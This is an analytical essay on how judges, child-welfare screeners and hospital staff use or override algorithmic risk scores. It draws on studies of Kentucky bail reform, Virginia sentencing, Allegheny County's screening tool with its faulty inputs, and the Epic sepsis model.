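After police booked someone into a Kentucky jail, a pretrial services officer employed by the courts interviewed the person and filled in a checklist. It included questions about earlier missed court dates, pending cases, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person had a verified local address (Albright 2024, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). The answers added up to a score from 0 to 24 for the risk that the person would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer usually phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and gave the risk level but not the score. The judge decided in a few minutes without seeing the defendant.

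The main decision for judges was whether to require money for release. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* explains that to leave jail, a defendant with cash bail must pay the full amount plus fees, and one with a 10 per cent bond must pay a tenth of the amount. State law allows judges to use money bail to ensure that people come to trial, but not to punish or detain them.

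Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown for a decade when the legislature passed House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011. Judges already had access to defendants' risk levels but used them inconsistently, and the law required them to consider the level in every case. It also made release without money bail the presumption for defendants at low or moderate risk, but there was no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who disagreed with the presumption had to give a reason, though saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough.

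The threshold was much more lenient than judges' existing practice. About 90 per cent of cases were at low or moderate risk, but before the law only 32 per cent of defendants got bail terms that required no money. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching what judges already did would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14.

### Fewer bail payments, but few extra releases

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* studied what followed, using data on more than one million criminal cases. Bail setting changed markedly, but the changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail initially rose by 13 percentage points. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

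The share of people who got out of jail rose much less. In a policy brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants at 63 per cent before the reform and 67 per cent after it. If judges had followed every recommendation, everyone in those two groups would have been released, a rise of 37 points instead of four. Within a couple of years, the release rate had fallen below its level before the law.

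If 13 more defendants in every 100 are released without paying and only four more are released in total, roughly nine of the 13 would have paid and been released anyway, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same defendants. Sparing those nine a payment may have mattered a great deal to them, but it did nothing to reduce the crowding that had prompted the law. Oddly, the release rate later fell below its old level even though some of the change in bail setting survived. Perhaps judges set higher amounts for the defendants who still had to pay, or the mix of people the police arrested had changed.

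Judges also varied widely. Some granted release without money bail to more than 70 per cent of their low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge granted it to 37 per cent, overruling the presumption in about two-thirds of these cases.

Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose along with releases. Supporters of risk scores had hoped for a better result. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that handing bail decisions to an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42 per cent with no change in crime. But that estimate compares judges working without an algorithm to an algorithm deciding alone, whereas judges in Kentucky used the score but still made the decisions. Kentucky's law also recommended leniency for nine in ten defendants without recommending detention for the rest, so any rise in releases could be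 expected to bring some increase in missed dates and arrests, however good the score was.

### The same score with new advice

A fall in compliance could mean that judges had lost interest in the score or that they had never agreed with the advice. Albright's study helps distinguish these explanations because officers calculated risk levels the same way before and after June 2011. Only the recommendation for low- and moderate-risk cases was new, and nothing changed for high-risk cases.

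Her argument begins with a judge who cares only about blame. Let p be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is rearrested, and M the blame that then falls on the judge. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and K the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge requires money when

p × M > q × K.

The risk level is evidence about p. The recommendation adds no evidence, since it follows mechanically from the level, but it may lower M, because a judge who took the legislature's advice can blame the legislature if something goes wrong. For a defendant with p = 0.15 and a judge with M = 10, q = 0.5 and K = 2, leniency has an expected loss of 1.5 and money bail has an expected loss of 1, so the judge requires money. If the recommendation reduces M to 6, the expected loss from leniency falls to 0.9 and the judge waives the money, even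 though the defendant's risk hasn't changed. If judges instead treat the system only as information about risk, the recommendation should have made no difference.

Albright tested this on about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. One method, differences-in-differences, compares the change among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases, which any general shift in the courts would also have affected. By this method, the recommendation raised the rate of bail without money by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31 per cent. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13, with an increase of 14.8 points from a baseline of 60 per cent at a score of 0, and 10.1 points from a baseline of 18 per cent at a score of 13.

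Her other method compares defendants on either side of the threshold. Those with 13 points are hardly safer than those with 14, but only those with 13 came with a recommendation. After the law, the rate of lenient bail was 13.7 percentage points higher just below the threshold than just above it. Not all of that gap comes from the recommendation, because between 14 and 13 points the label also changes from "high" to "moderate" and the share of defendants with a felony conviction drops from around 60 to around 40 per cent. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation, which is nearly half of the 16 per cent rate of lenient bail among defendants with a score of 14.

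The main weakness is the period before House Bill 463, which lasts less than three months because the state changed its scoring method in March 2011. Some judges also may not have heard the risk level on the phone until the law made them consider it. In that case, the earlier gap of 6.1 points understates the effect of the label, and some of the 7.6 points is due to the label rather than the advice.

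Albright estimates how often judges heard the label before the law from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 after it. If the label had its full effect only when judges heard it, they heard it in about 81 per cent of cases before the law (6.7 ÷ 8.3). Scaling up the earlier gap accordingly gives 7.5 points, which leaves 6.2 points as the effect of the recommendation.

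The correction is only approximate, because 6.7 and 8.3 are estimates and the difference between them is not statistically significant. By the same calculation, if judges had heard the level in 60 per cent of cases, the recommendation would account for about 3.5 points, and at about 45 per cent it would have no effect. For it to have no effect, the percentage used in the correction would have to be far wrong, and the 15-point estimate from the wider comparison makes that even less likely.

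Judges responded to both the score and the advice. At the low–moderate boundary, the label alone shifted decisions by about eight points, and at the moderate–high threshold the advice added a similar amount. It is less certain why the advice worked. Albright's results fit her account of reputational cover, but judges might also have felt bound to obey a statute, or preferred not to have to give a reason. A software company's recommendation might not have had the same effect as the legislature's.

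Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the advice than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention after accounting for differing regional trends. The two findings are compatible because Albright looked at bail terms for people with the same score, while Stevenson looked at who stayed in jail.

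### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia had lengthened sentences for violent offenders and required felons to serve at least 85 per cent of their time. Fearing crowded prisons, the legislature asked its sentencing commission for a tool to identify the 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders least likely to offend again, so that judges could divert them. Diversion meant probation or another community sanction, though someone bound for prison could instead get a shorter stay in jail. The state adopted the tool in 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud.

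Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just either side of the cutoff. Those who barely qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The score therefore influenced sentences, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended diversion. The tool had no effect on the total number of people incarcerated because judges had, in effect, moved jail time from people with low scores to people with high ones.

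That exchange should still have reduced crime if the people now going to prison were more likely to reoffend than those now avoiding it. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and they examined several possible reasons. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so prison was not cancelling the benefit of locking up riskier people by making them more likely to reoffend. Another possible reason was that the tool predicted poorly. Even a tool they built themselves under ideal conditions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending, though both that tool and the one judges used could sort many offenders into higher-risk and lower-risk groups.

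A better-supported reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Age is among the strongest predictors of crime, so young offenders get high risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, and their sentences rose by 12 per cent. In a simulation in which judges fully complied with the tool, the increases were 15 points and 53 per cent. Someone who counted only disagreements with the tool would record many of these decisions as under-reliance, but the judges may have believed the score and still thought that a 19-year-old should have another chance.

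Stevenson and Doleac also report that use of the scores appeared to decline over time, and suggest that judges did not find them useful.

### Why reliance might fade

Only something that changed after the scores were introduced can explain why judges followed them less over time. Judges had their own goals from the start, such as leniency for young people, so these goals are a good explanation for low compliance but a poor one for its decline. The same is true of local resources. Some Virginia judges may have lacked community programmes to divert people to, though diversion was also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

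Political risk might affect how judges use risk scores. Kentucky elects its circuit judges, and Virginia's legislature appoints and reappoints its judges. In interviews, many Virginia judges mentioned that releasing someone who reoffends does them more political harm than jailing someone who would not have. A recommendation to release gives judges some protection from blame. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders offers a hint of this. It allowed only for longer sentences, but sentences fell on average after the state adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score may have given judges cover to be lenient.

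This kind of cover could become less effective over time. A judge who blames a new law in 2011 has a better excuse than one who blames it four years later, when people know how easily judges can override it. Albright cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, and a few such arrests over the years could bring back old habits. Elections alone would not explain a steady decline, because judges are harsher when an election is near, which should produce a cycle. In New Jersey, where governors appoint the judges and supported bail reform, the jail population fell sharply, which suggests that judges' incentives matter. But New Jersey adopted a broad package of changes along with its risk score, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those incentives.

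One-sided feedback would also produce a decline. If a judge releases 500 low-risk defendants and 50 of them miss court or are rearrested, the judge will hear about some or all of those failures but will never find out which jailed defendants would have come to court. The judge therefore sees only mistakes of leniency, and these accumulate. Visible mistakes also set off algorithm aversion in the laboratory. If one-sided feedback is the cause, judges should become stricter after a defendant they released misses court or is rearrested, and court records could show whether they do.

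If compliance fell because training lapsed, it should have fallen furthest among judges who took office after the reform began, and it should recover after a refresher course. The Kentucky data identify the judge in each case, so researchers could compare these newer judges with those already in office, but the published results on habits and erosion are not evidence for this explanation.

Lastly, judges may have learned where the score was wrong. They hear about the alleged incident, which a checklist covers only roughly, and with experience they may have come to recognise defendants who were riskier than their low scores suggested. Some overrides surely correct such errors. But if this explains the overrides, the people whom judges refused to release should have been riskier than their scores implied. In Virginia, judges' leniency towards young defendants did not correct an error in the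 score, because these defendants had both high scores and a high risk of reoffending.

A judge can also override a recommendation without doubting the score. A Kentucky judge can accept that a defendant is at moderate risk and still think that moderate-risk defendants should post money bail. The threshold covered 90 per cent of cases, so much of the disagreement was probably about the threshold. Political cover that weakens over time and one-sided feedback are the most natural explanations for a decline, but neither study shows that they caused this one.

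In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges varied greatly in their use of risk assessment and, when surveyed, had divided attitudes towards it. Average use across the state can therefore fall for several reasons at once, since one judge may worry about re-election while another may never have liked risk assessment.

### The change of score in July 2013

On 1 July 2013, judges in all 120 Kentucky counties began using a different score, the Public Safety Assessment. Its developers derived the weights for its nine risk factors from 750,000 observations. This model update came in the middle of the period over which compliance declined.

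The words "low" and "moderate" may have covered different people from that day on. Suppose the old score put 90 defendants in 100 at low or moderate risk and the new one put 80 there. If judges went on making exactly the same decisions, the ten people reclassified as high risk would drop out of the group recommended for lenient bail. Judges would tend to have treated these people strictly, so the share of the group who got lenient bail would rise, and compliance would seem to improve. If the new score moved people in the other direction, compliance would seem to fall. Albright's analysis therefore stops at June 2013, and the loss of more than half the initial gain by 2016 can't be attributed wholly to judges' attitudes towards one score. A measure that includes every defendant, such as the overall release rate, avoids the problem of changing labels but still mixes judges' response to the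 new score with their weariness of the old advice.

To separate them, a researcher could calculate both scores for the same defendants, including those arrested before the switch, and look at decisions for those whom both scores place at low or moderate risk. The recommendation for these defendants would not have changed in July 2013, so a sudden change in judges' decisions then would suggest a response to the new tool itself.

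The Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that, under the new score, Kentucky had cut crime among defendants on pretrial release by close to 15 per cent while releasing more defendants. A comparison over such a short period can mislead, because defendants whose cases are still open have had less time to be rearrested than those whose cases have finished. A recent group can therefore look safer than an earlier one merely because researchers counted too soon. Even with complete data, a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the score from the effects of anything else that changed in those months.

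### Separating learning from neglect

House Bill 463 took effect for every Kentucky judge on the same day. Except for judges appointed later, all of them therefore reached three years' experience of the new rules in 2014, and none first used the rules that year. Researchers cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of the year in such data. Compliance might fall because judges learn when to disagree with the scores or because they stop paying attention to them. It might also fall because defendants or politics change, which would affect even a judge who had never seen a score.

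Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a way to measure these influences separately. They designed it mainly for healthcare, but it would suit courts. Each estimand (quantity to be estimated) compares the average outcome at a time t under two histories. Yₜ(a, b) denotes that outcome, where a is 1 if judges had the score in all their earlier cases and 0 if they had it in none, and b is 1 if they have it now and 0 if they don't.

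| Effect | Definition | Comparison in a court |
|---|---|---|
| Global | τₜ = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0) | Judges who have always had the score against judges who never have |
| Immediate | δₜ = Yₜ(0, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0) | Judges who get the score for the first time against judges who never have |
| Habituation | Δₜ = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 1) | Judges used to the score against judges who get it for the first time |
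| Skilling | λₜ = Yₜ(1, 0) − Yₜ(0, 0) | Judges who have just lost the score against judges who never had it |

Suppose that in the third year, judges who have never had a score make 70 good decisions out of 100. Judges seeing it for the first time make 76, those who have always had it make 72, and those who have just lost it make 66. The immediate effect is +6 and the habituation effect is −4, which add up to a global effect of +2. The score helps judges a good deal at first and then much of the benefit wears off, but a trial that reported only the +2 would make the score seem barely worth having. The skilling effect of −4 would mean that judges had become worse at deciding alone, a worry that the Polish colonoscopy study raised about doctors.

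The change in the global effect since the start also splits in two:

τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ.

If the score led to 9 extra good decisions in the first year, that benefit has since fallen by 7, to 2. A drop in the immediate effect from 9 to 6 accounts for 3 of the 7, and was caused by something other than exposure, such as a new mix of defendants. Habituation accounts for the other 4.

To estimate all this, Wang and Baiocchi recommend what they call a stepped double wedge trial. It randomly assigns judges to have the score throughout, never have it, start having it on various dates, or lose it on various dates. At any time, some judges therefore have long experience with the score, some have none, and some are on their first day with it, while all face the same kinds of defendant. A simpler and common design randomises whether the judge sees the score in each case. That design generally gives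 a biased estimate when exposure changes behaviour, because a judge who has seen the score in 200 earlier cases may still be influenced by that experience when the score is hidden. In their review, only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes at all.

Compliance and outcomes together then show whether judges have learned or merely stopped paying attention. If experienced judges follow the score less than newcomers do, they have learned when to disagree with it if their decisions are better, and are neglecting helpful advice if their decisions are worse. Judges can also get used to a score and follow it too readily, in which case compliance rises while decisions get worse. The estimates would not reveal the judges' reasons, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews for that. If newcomers had just attended a course, the estimates also would not separate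 the effect of experience from that of lapsed training, unless experienced judges were also randomly assigned a refresher.

Courts would present further difficulties. The method requires that one judge's decisions not depend on what another judge has been assigned, but judges in the same courthouse talk. It also requires that the algorithm stay fixed throughout, so Kentucky's switch in July 2013 would have forced a trial to end or start again. Researchers would also have to define a good decision. If they measured only whether defendants came to court and stayed out of trouble, jailing everyone would produce the best results. The measure must therefore include the harm of detention, and Kentucky's judges and legislators disagreed about how large that harm is. A state could still learn a lot at little expense by introducing a new score county by county in a random order instead of everywhere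 on one day.

### Current use in courts

American courts use these scores widely. In their brief, Stevenson and Doleac counted dozens of jurisdictions and at least six entire states with pretrial scores in 2018, and at least 28 states that used risk assessment in sentencing. Albright cites a 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center that found at least one such algorithm in every state's criminal justice system. These counts are several years old, and they measure adoption, which was a poor guide to what judges did in Kentucky and Virginia.

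Randomised evidence from courtrooms is much scarcer. Wang and Baiocchi describe a field experiment by Imai and colleagues (2023) in which a judge had an algorithm's help with pretrial release decisions in randomly chosen cases. Imai and colleagues found no evidence that help in one case affected the judge's later decisions, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

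## Wrong scores in Allegheny County's child-welfare screening

In Kentucky and Virginia, researchers could count how often judges overrode a score, but they could rarely tell whether the overridden score was wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this easier to check. The county's child-welfare hotline uses a computed score to help decide which families to investigate, and in the tool's early period the screen often showed the wrong score without the staff knowing. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared the staff's decisions with both the correct scores and the displayed ones.

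### What the hotline staff see

State law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. For the rest, which include reports of neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, a call screener gathers the facts and a supervisor decides whether to investigate. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017, and the county could decide whether to investigate 11,751 of them. A typical report took 30 to 60 minutes to process.

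Since August 2016, screeners have also had to run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before the decision becomes final. The tool collects county records on everyone named in the report, including child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation and mental-health records. The first version contained two models. One estimated the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, where 20 meant the child was in the riskiest 5%. The screener saw one number, the highest score that either model gave any child in the report.

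If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which made an investigation the default. Despite the name, supervisors could override the flag and often did. While the first version was in use, the county investigated 61 per cent of flagged reports and 31 per cent of those with low scores. The investigators who visited the families could not see the score, so their findings are a partly independent check on the hotline's choices.

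### Inputs that came back as zero

The main fault was that database queries run during a call wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had hardly any. The county's 2019 document describes a programming mistake that would produce this fault, though it doesn't explicitly mention the fault itself. Some queries searched the tables for completed records while the information was still in temporary tables, where it stays until staff finish entering it. Before the launch, researchers had checked that the county's system gave the same scores as their own for past cases. The records of those cases were already complete, so the check could not have found the fault if this mistake was the cause.

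In a survey a few months after the launch, nearly three-quarters of call screeners said they occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 per cent said they often did. Such reports are a poor way to detect errors, because a tool that works perfectly will also surprise its users. The county fixed two problems with missing and duplicate identity numbers in November 2016, but the zeros went unnoticed for longer. The Department of Human Services later conceded that its quality checks had been too weak. Staff also had to find drift by hand. For example, the categories for mental-health diagnoses had changed, which made some inputs much more or less common than in the data used to build the model.

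In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the inputs afterwards and ran them through the model to get the score that each screener should have seen. A few differences between the recalculated scores and those shown were not caused by the fault, since the person named as the perpetrator may change after the call. The researchers could not reproduce the fault, so they could not say what wrong scores it would have given families reported before the launch.

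*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes the errors as often mild. A 2022 follow-up with the same title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, gives counts that suggest this understates the problem. Of 10,946 reports, the displayed score was right in 2,458, too low in 5,836 and too high in 2,652. Few scores were wrong by more than five points, but a small error can move a case across a threshold. Of the 2,849 reports that should have carried a flag, 1,958 (69 per cent) did not. The fault mostly removed flags, as only 41 reports had one that they shouldn't have had.

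### Screening before and after the launch

The 2020 study covers 11,802 reports. It leaves out those without a score, those that the law required the county to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. The share of reports investigated stayed at about 45 per cent after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. Among reports that deserved a flag, however, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

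The follow-up compares 12,680 reports from before the launch with the 10,946 from after it. Its sample and rates differ from those of the earlier study. The share of reports investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent among those that deserved a flag and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the others. Fogliato and colleagues also adjusted for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. Their estimate implies that the odds of an investigation (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) rose about 3.2-fold for reports that deserved a flag, relative to others with the same score. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.7 to 3.9.

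Most of those reports never displayed the flag, and the county investigated them about as often as the ones that did, so the rise is hard to attribute to the default. The displayed score was usually still high, and the tool may have drawn attention to families' histories more generally. The Department of Human Services concluded that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model. In Kentucky, by contrast, new advice attached to an old score changed judges' decisions.

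### Decisions on the wrong scores

The clearest evidence that staff overrode wrong scores concerns scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15. The county investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underscored families for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Among reports that warranted a flag, the rate of investigation hardly depended on the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

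The follow-up found that, among reports with the same correct score, those displayed with too low a score had about 1.7 times the odds of an investigation. If staff had only corrected for the errors, they would have treated both groups alike. The underscored families were probably at higher risk in ways the correct score missed, since after an investigation they also had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. The errors were not random, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from the features of a case.

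There is much less evidence on false alarms. In the 2020 study, the county investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports and 57 per cent of the wrongly flagged ones, so staff overrode wrong flags more often than flags overall. But chance alone could explain the gap if that sample contained about as many wrong flags as the follow-up, which had 41, because the 57 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

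The follow-up instead compares wrongly flagged reports with similar ones that had no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged reports (p = 0.02, which missed the researchers' threshold of 0.01), and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a hint of automation bias. Both results could be true, since staff may follow wrong flags less often than correct ones and still investigate some families needlessly because of them.

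### Whether anyone detected the errors

A decision can count as a "corrective override" even if the screener never looked at the score, although the term suggests that she judged the score wrong and rejected it. For example, a teacher might report that a boy keeps coming to school hungry, and the file might show that a court removed his sister two years ago. The query returns a zero, so the screen shows 9 instead of 17. If the screener recommends an investigation because of the sister's removal, without looking at the score, her decision will still appear in the data as a correction.

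Even if all staff ignored the tool, their decisions would still match the correct scores better than the faulty ones, because the correct scores summarise the files that staff read. De-Arteaga and colleagues can rule out that staff ignored the tool entirely, since decisions changed when it was introduced. But this doesn't establish how often staff considered a particular score and decided not to trust it.

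Either way, staff could still decide well because they had the call itself and the full records, which the fault did not affect, and many had screened calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably mattered but could not test whether they did. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the zeros, or it might have led staff to stop reading the files.

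Having the right information does not by itself stop people from following wrong advice, since Skitka's students followed wrong instructions with accurate gauges in front of them. But the students were also busy flying, while a screener spends half an hour or more on a report. Some screeners told the county's evaluators that they had already searched the records by the time the score appeared, which would make the score a second opinion.

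In late 2017, when the office was short of staff, hotline screeners began sorting calls by apparent seriousness before running the tool. The pressure of work did not make them rely more on the score, although research on automation bias might lead one to expect that. Some reports they had set aside as not serious turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. Managers had no monitoring in place to catch this, and the Department of Human Services says it was lucky to find out.

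Other child-welfare workers seem similarly hard to sway. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones, but were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they said it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context.

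So Allegheny may be fairly typical of child welfare, but it is a poor guide to places where the decision-maker has little besides the score. A Kentucky judge who hears only a risk level and a short description by phone could hardly notice a query that returned zeros. It is also unclear whether screeners hired after 2016, who have never worked without the tool, would read the files as closely as earlier hires. If staff compensate well for a broken tool, fewer things go visibly wrong, which may be one reason such a fault can last.

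### Later versions

The county replaced the tool in late 2018, and *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the changes. The designers dropped the model that predicted new reports, because high scores could come from custody disputes in which relatives kept phoning about the same thing, and because Black children were most over-represented at the reporting stage. They also removed data on public benefits and most of the mental-health fields, which no longer matched the older data. At screeners' request, they added the current allegation, which they had first left out because they thought staff could judge it better themselves.

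Version 2 also changed the defaults. If the score was above 17 and the report included a child under 16, a "high-risk protocol" applied and the default was to investigate. If the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12, a "low-risk protocol" applied and the default was not to investigate. In both cases the screen displayed the protocol instead of a number. Supervisors who overrode the high-risk default had to justify it in writing.

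These changes could alter how a family was treated even if nothing about the family had changed. For example, a family might have two children, aged 9 and 7, with removal scores of 12 and 7 and re-report scores of 15 and 11. Version 1 would have displayed 15. If the new removal model gave the children the same scores as the old one, Version 2 would display 12 and let staff decide whether to investigate. By April 2024, the low-risk protocol covered scores up to 12 if all the children were 7 or older, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), so the default would be not to investigate this family.

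The county gave its staff clearer notice than many software users get. Version 2 had a new display, partly to remind screeners that the model was different, and a public report in April 2019 listed and explained the changes. But the Department of Human Services cites interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, published in 2022, in which screeners did not know which data the tool used. Some reran it with slightly altered details to find out, and others felt pressure to follow it. The department says its leaders drive changes to the protocols, using input from frontline staff and its own analyses. In 2024 it planned better training and individual feedback on overrides.

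The dates of the later versions are less clear. Version 2 went live around the start of December 2018, and a graph in the 2024 report shows Version 3 scores from July 2019. But an evaluation on the department's website gives 27 October 2019 as the date of "full implementation" of the new type of model.

That evaluation, by Stanford researchers, compared the following 17 months with a period before any tool existed. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, reports that the chance of an investigation rose by two percentage points. The share of investigated children whose families then received services fell by eight points. It fell by nearly as large a proportion for reports that the law required the county to investigate, where the tool played no part. Other policies had changed and the pandemic had begun, so the comparison is weak evidence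 about any one version of the model.

### Criticism and the county's replies

Critics' main objections are that the tool learns from public agencies' records, which hold more information about families who are poor, Black or disabled, and that it predicts what the child-welfare system will do rather than whether a child will come to harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts whether a court will remove the child.

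The county replies that judges decide removals and that every party has a lawyer. Removal is therefore a better outcome to predict than an agency's own decision, though a judge normally sees a family only after the agency has investigated it. The county also cites hospital records. Slides from a webinar by APHSA (2020), an association of human-services agencies, report that children with a removal score of 20 were 17 times as likely as those with a score of 1 to need hospital treatment for an assault, but only 1.4 times as likely to need it for an accidental fall. This difference shows that the scores carry some information about harm.

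The results for Version 2 are weaker. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that a high-risk report was associated with 1.6 times the odds of an injury from abuse among non-Black children but only 1.23 times among Black children. As a check, they looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause. Among all children, a high-risk report was associated with 1.23 times the odds of cancer, with a range of 0.95 to 1.61. That range includes the 1.46 they found for abusive injuries, so we can't conclude from this check that the score identifies abuse in particular.

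The county says the tool reduces racial disparities. Its main evidence is a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023), which found that the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children in the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. In its summary, the county calls this study independent, but two of the study's three authors helped design the tool. Fogliato and colleagues, whose data end in 2017, found a gap of nine points both before and after the launch. They also calculated that investigating the highest-scoring cases automatically would have widened it to 15. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods, so the effect may have appeared only with the later versions.

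The county says the tool is still in use. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article hostile to such tools, says that a federal inquiry into disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also says that the federal government has offered child-welfare agencies $6 million to pilot similar systems.

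## Hospital sepsis alerts before and after the pandemic

Hundreds of American hospitals get sepsis alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model. The alerts reach staff who are busy with other patients, and they can repeat several times a day for the same person. Staff have to judge the patient's condition and decide how much attention to give the next alert. Allegheny's call screeners, by contrast, ran their tool once for each report, and some had already read the family's records when they saw the score. Researchers have measured the Epic model's accuracy repeatedly, but there is much less evidence on how staff respond to its alerts.

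### From patient record to alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse, have many other causes. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software to hospitals, released a model to warn staff of sepsis early. Hospitals had good reasons to use it because it came with software they already had and federal agencies judge them on sepsis care.

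*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first version works. Every 20 minutes (other researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital say 15), the model takes the latest data from the patient's record, gives each item a fixed weight, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic suggests an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the hospital chose 6. For example, if a patient scores 4 at noon and a nurse records a fever and a faster pulse at 12.10, the score might rise to 7 at 12.20 and trigger an alert.

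### Accuracy at Michigan before the pandemic

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model ranked a stay with sepsis above one without it 63 per cent of the time (an area under the curve of 0.63), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

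At a threshold of 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. By subtraction, it produced alerts in 843 stays with sepsis and 6,128 without.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 (about 12 per cent) involved sepsis, compared with about 5 per cent of stays without one. Sepsis was therefore more likely after an alert, but a nurse who checks every flagged patient will find no sepsis in seven out of eight. If she checks ten flagged patients in a row, there is more than a one-in-four chance that none has sepsis. She will also see patients develop sepsis without an alert, since the model missed two-thirds of cases. She would be right to treat both an alert and its absence as weak evidence.

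Many of the correct alerts would not have helped her either. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients, or one in every 38 patients with an alert, had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defence, saying in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model would probably have identified them when staff might otherwise have missed them. That would be a substantial benefit if staff were still reading the alerts carefully by the 38th patient. Epic also said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that nurses and attending physicians should have a higher one. But the researchers' threshold of 6 is within the range Epic recommends. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could only add to the 1,709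 missed cases.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. He says Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but its definition is imprecise and isn't the one that matters to patients.

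### More alerts from fewer patients

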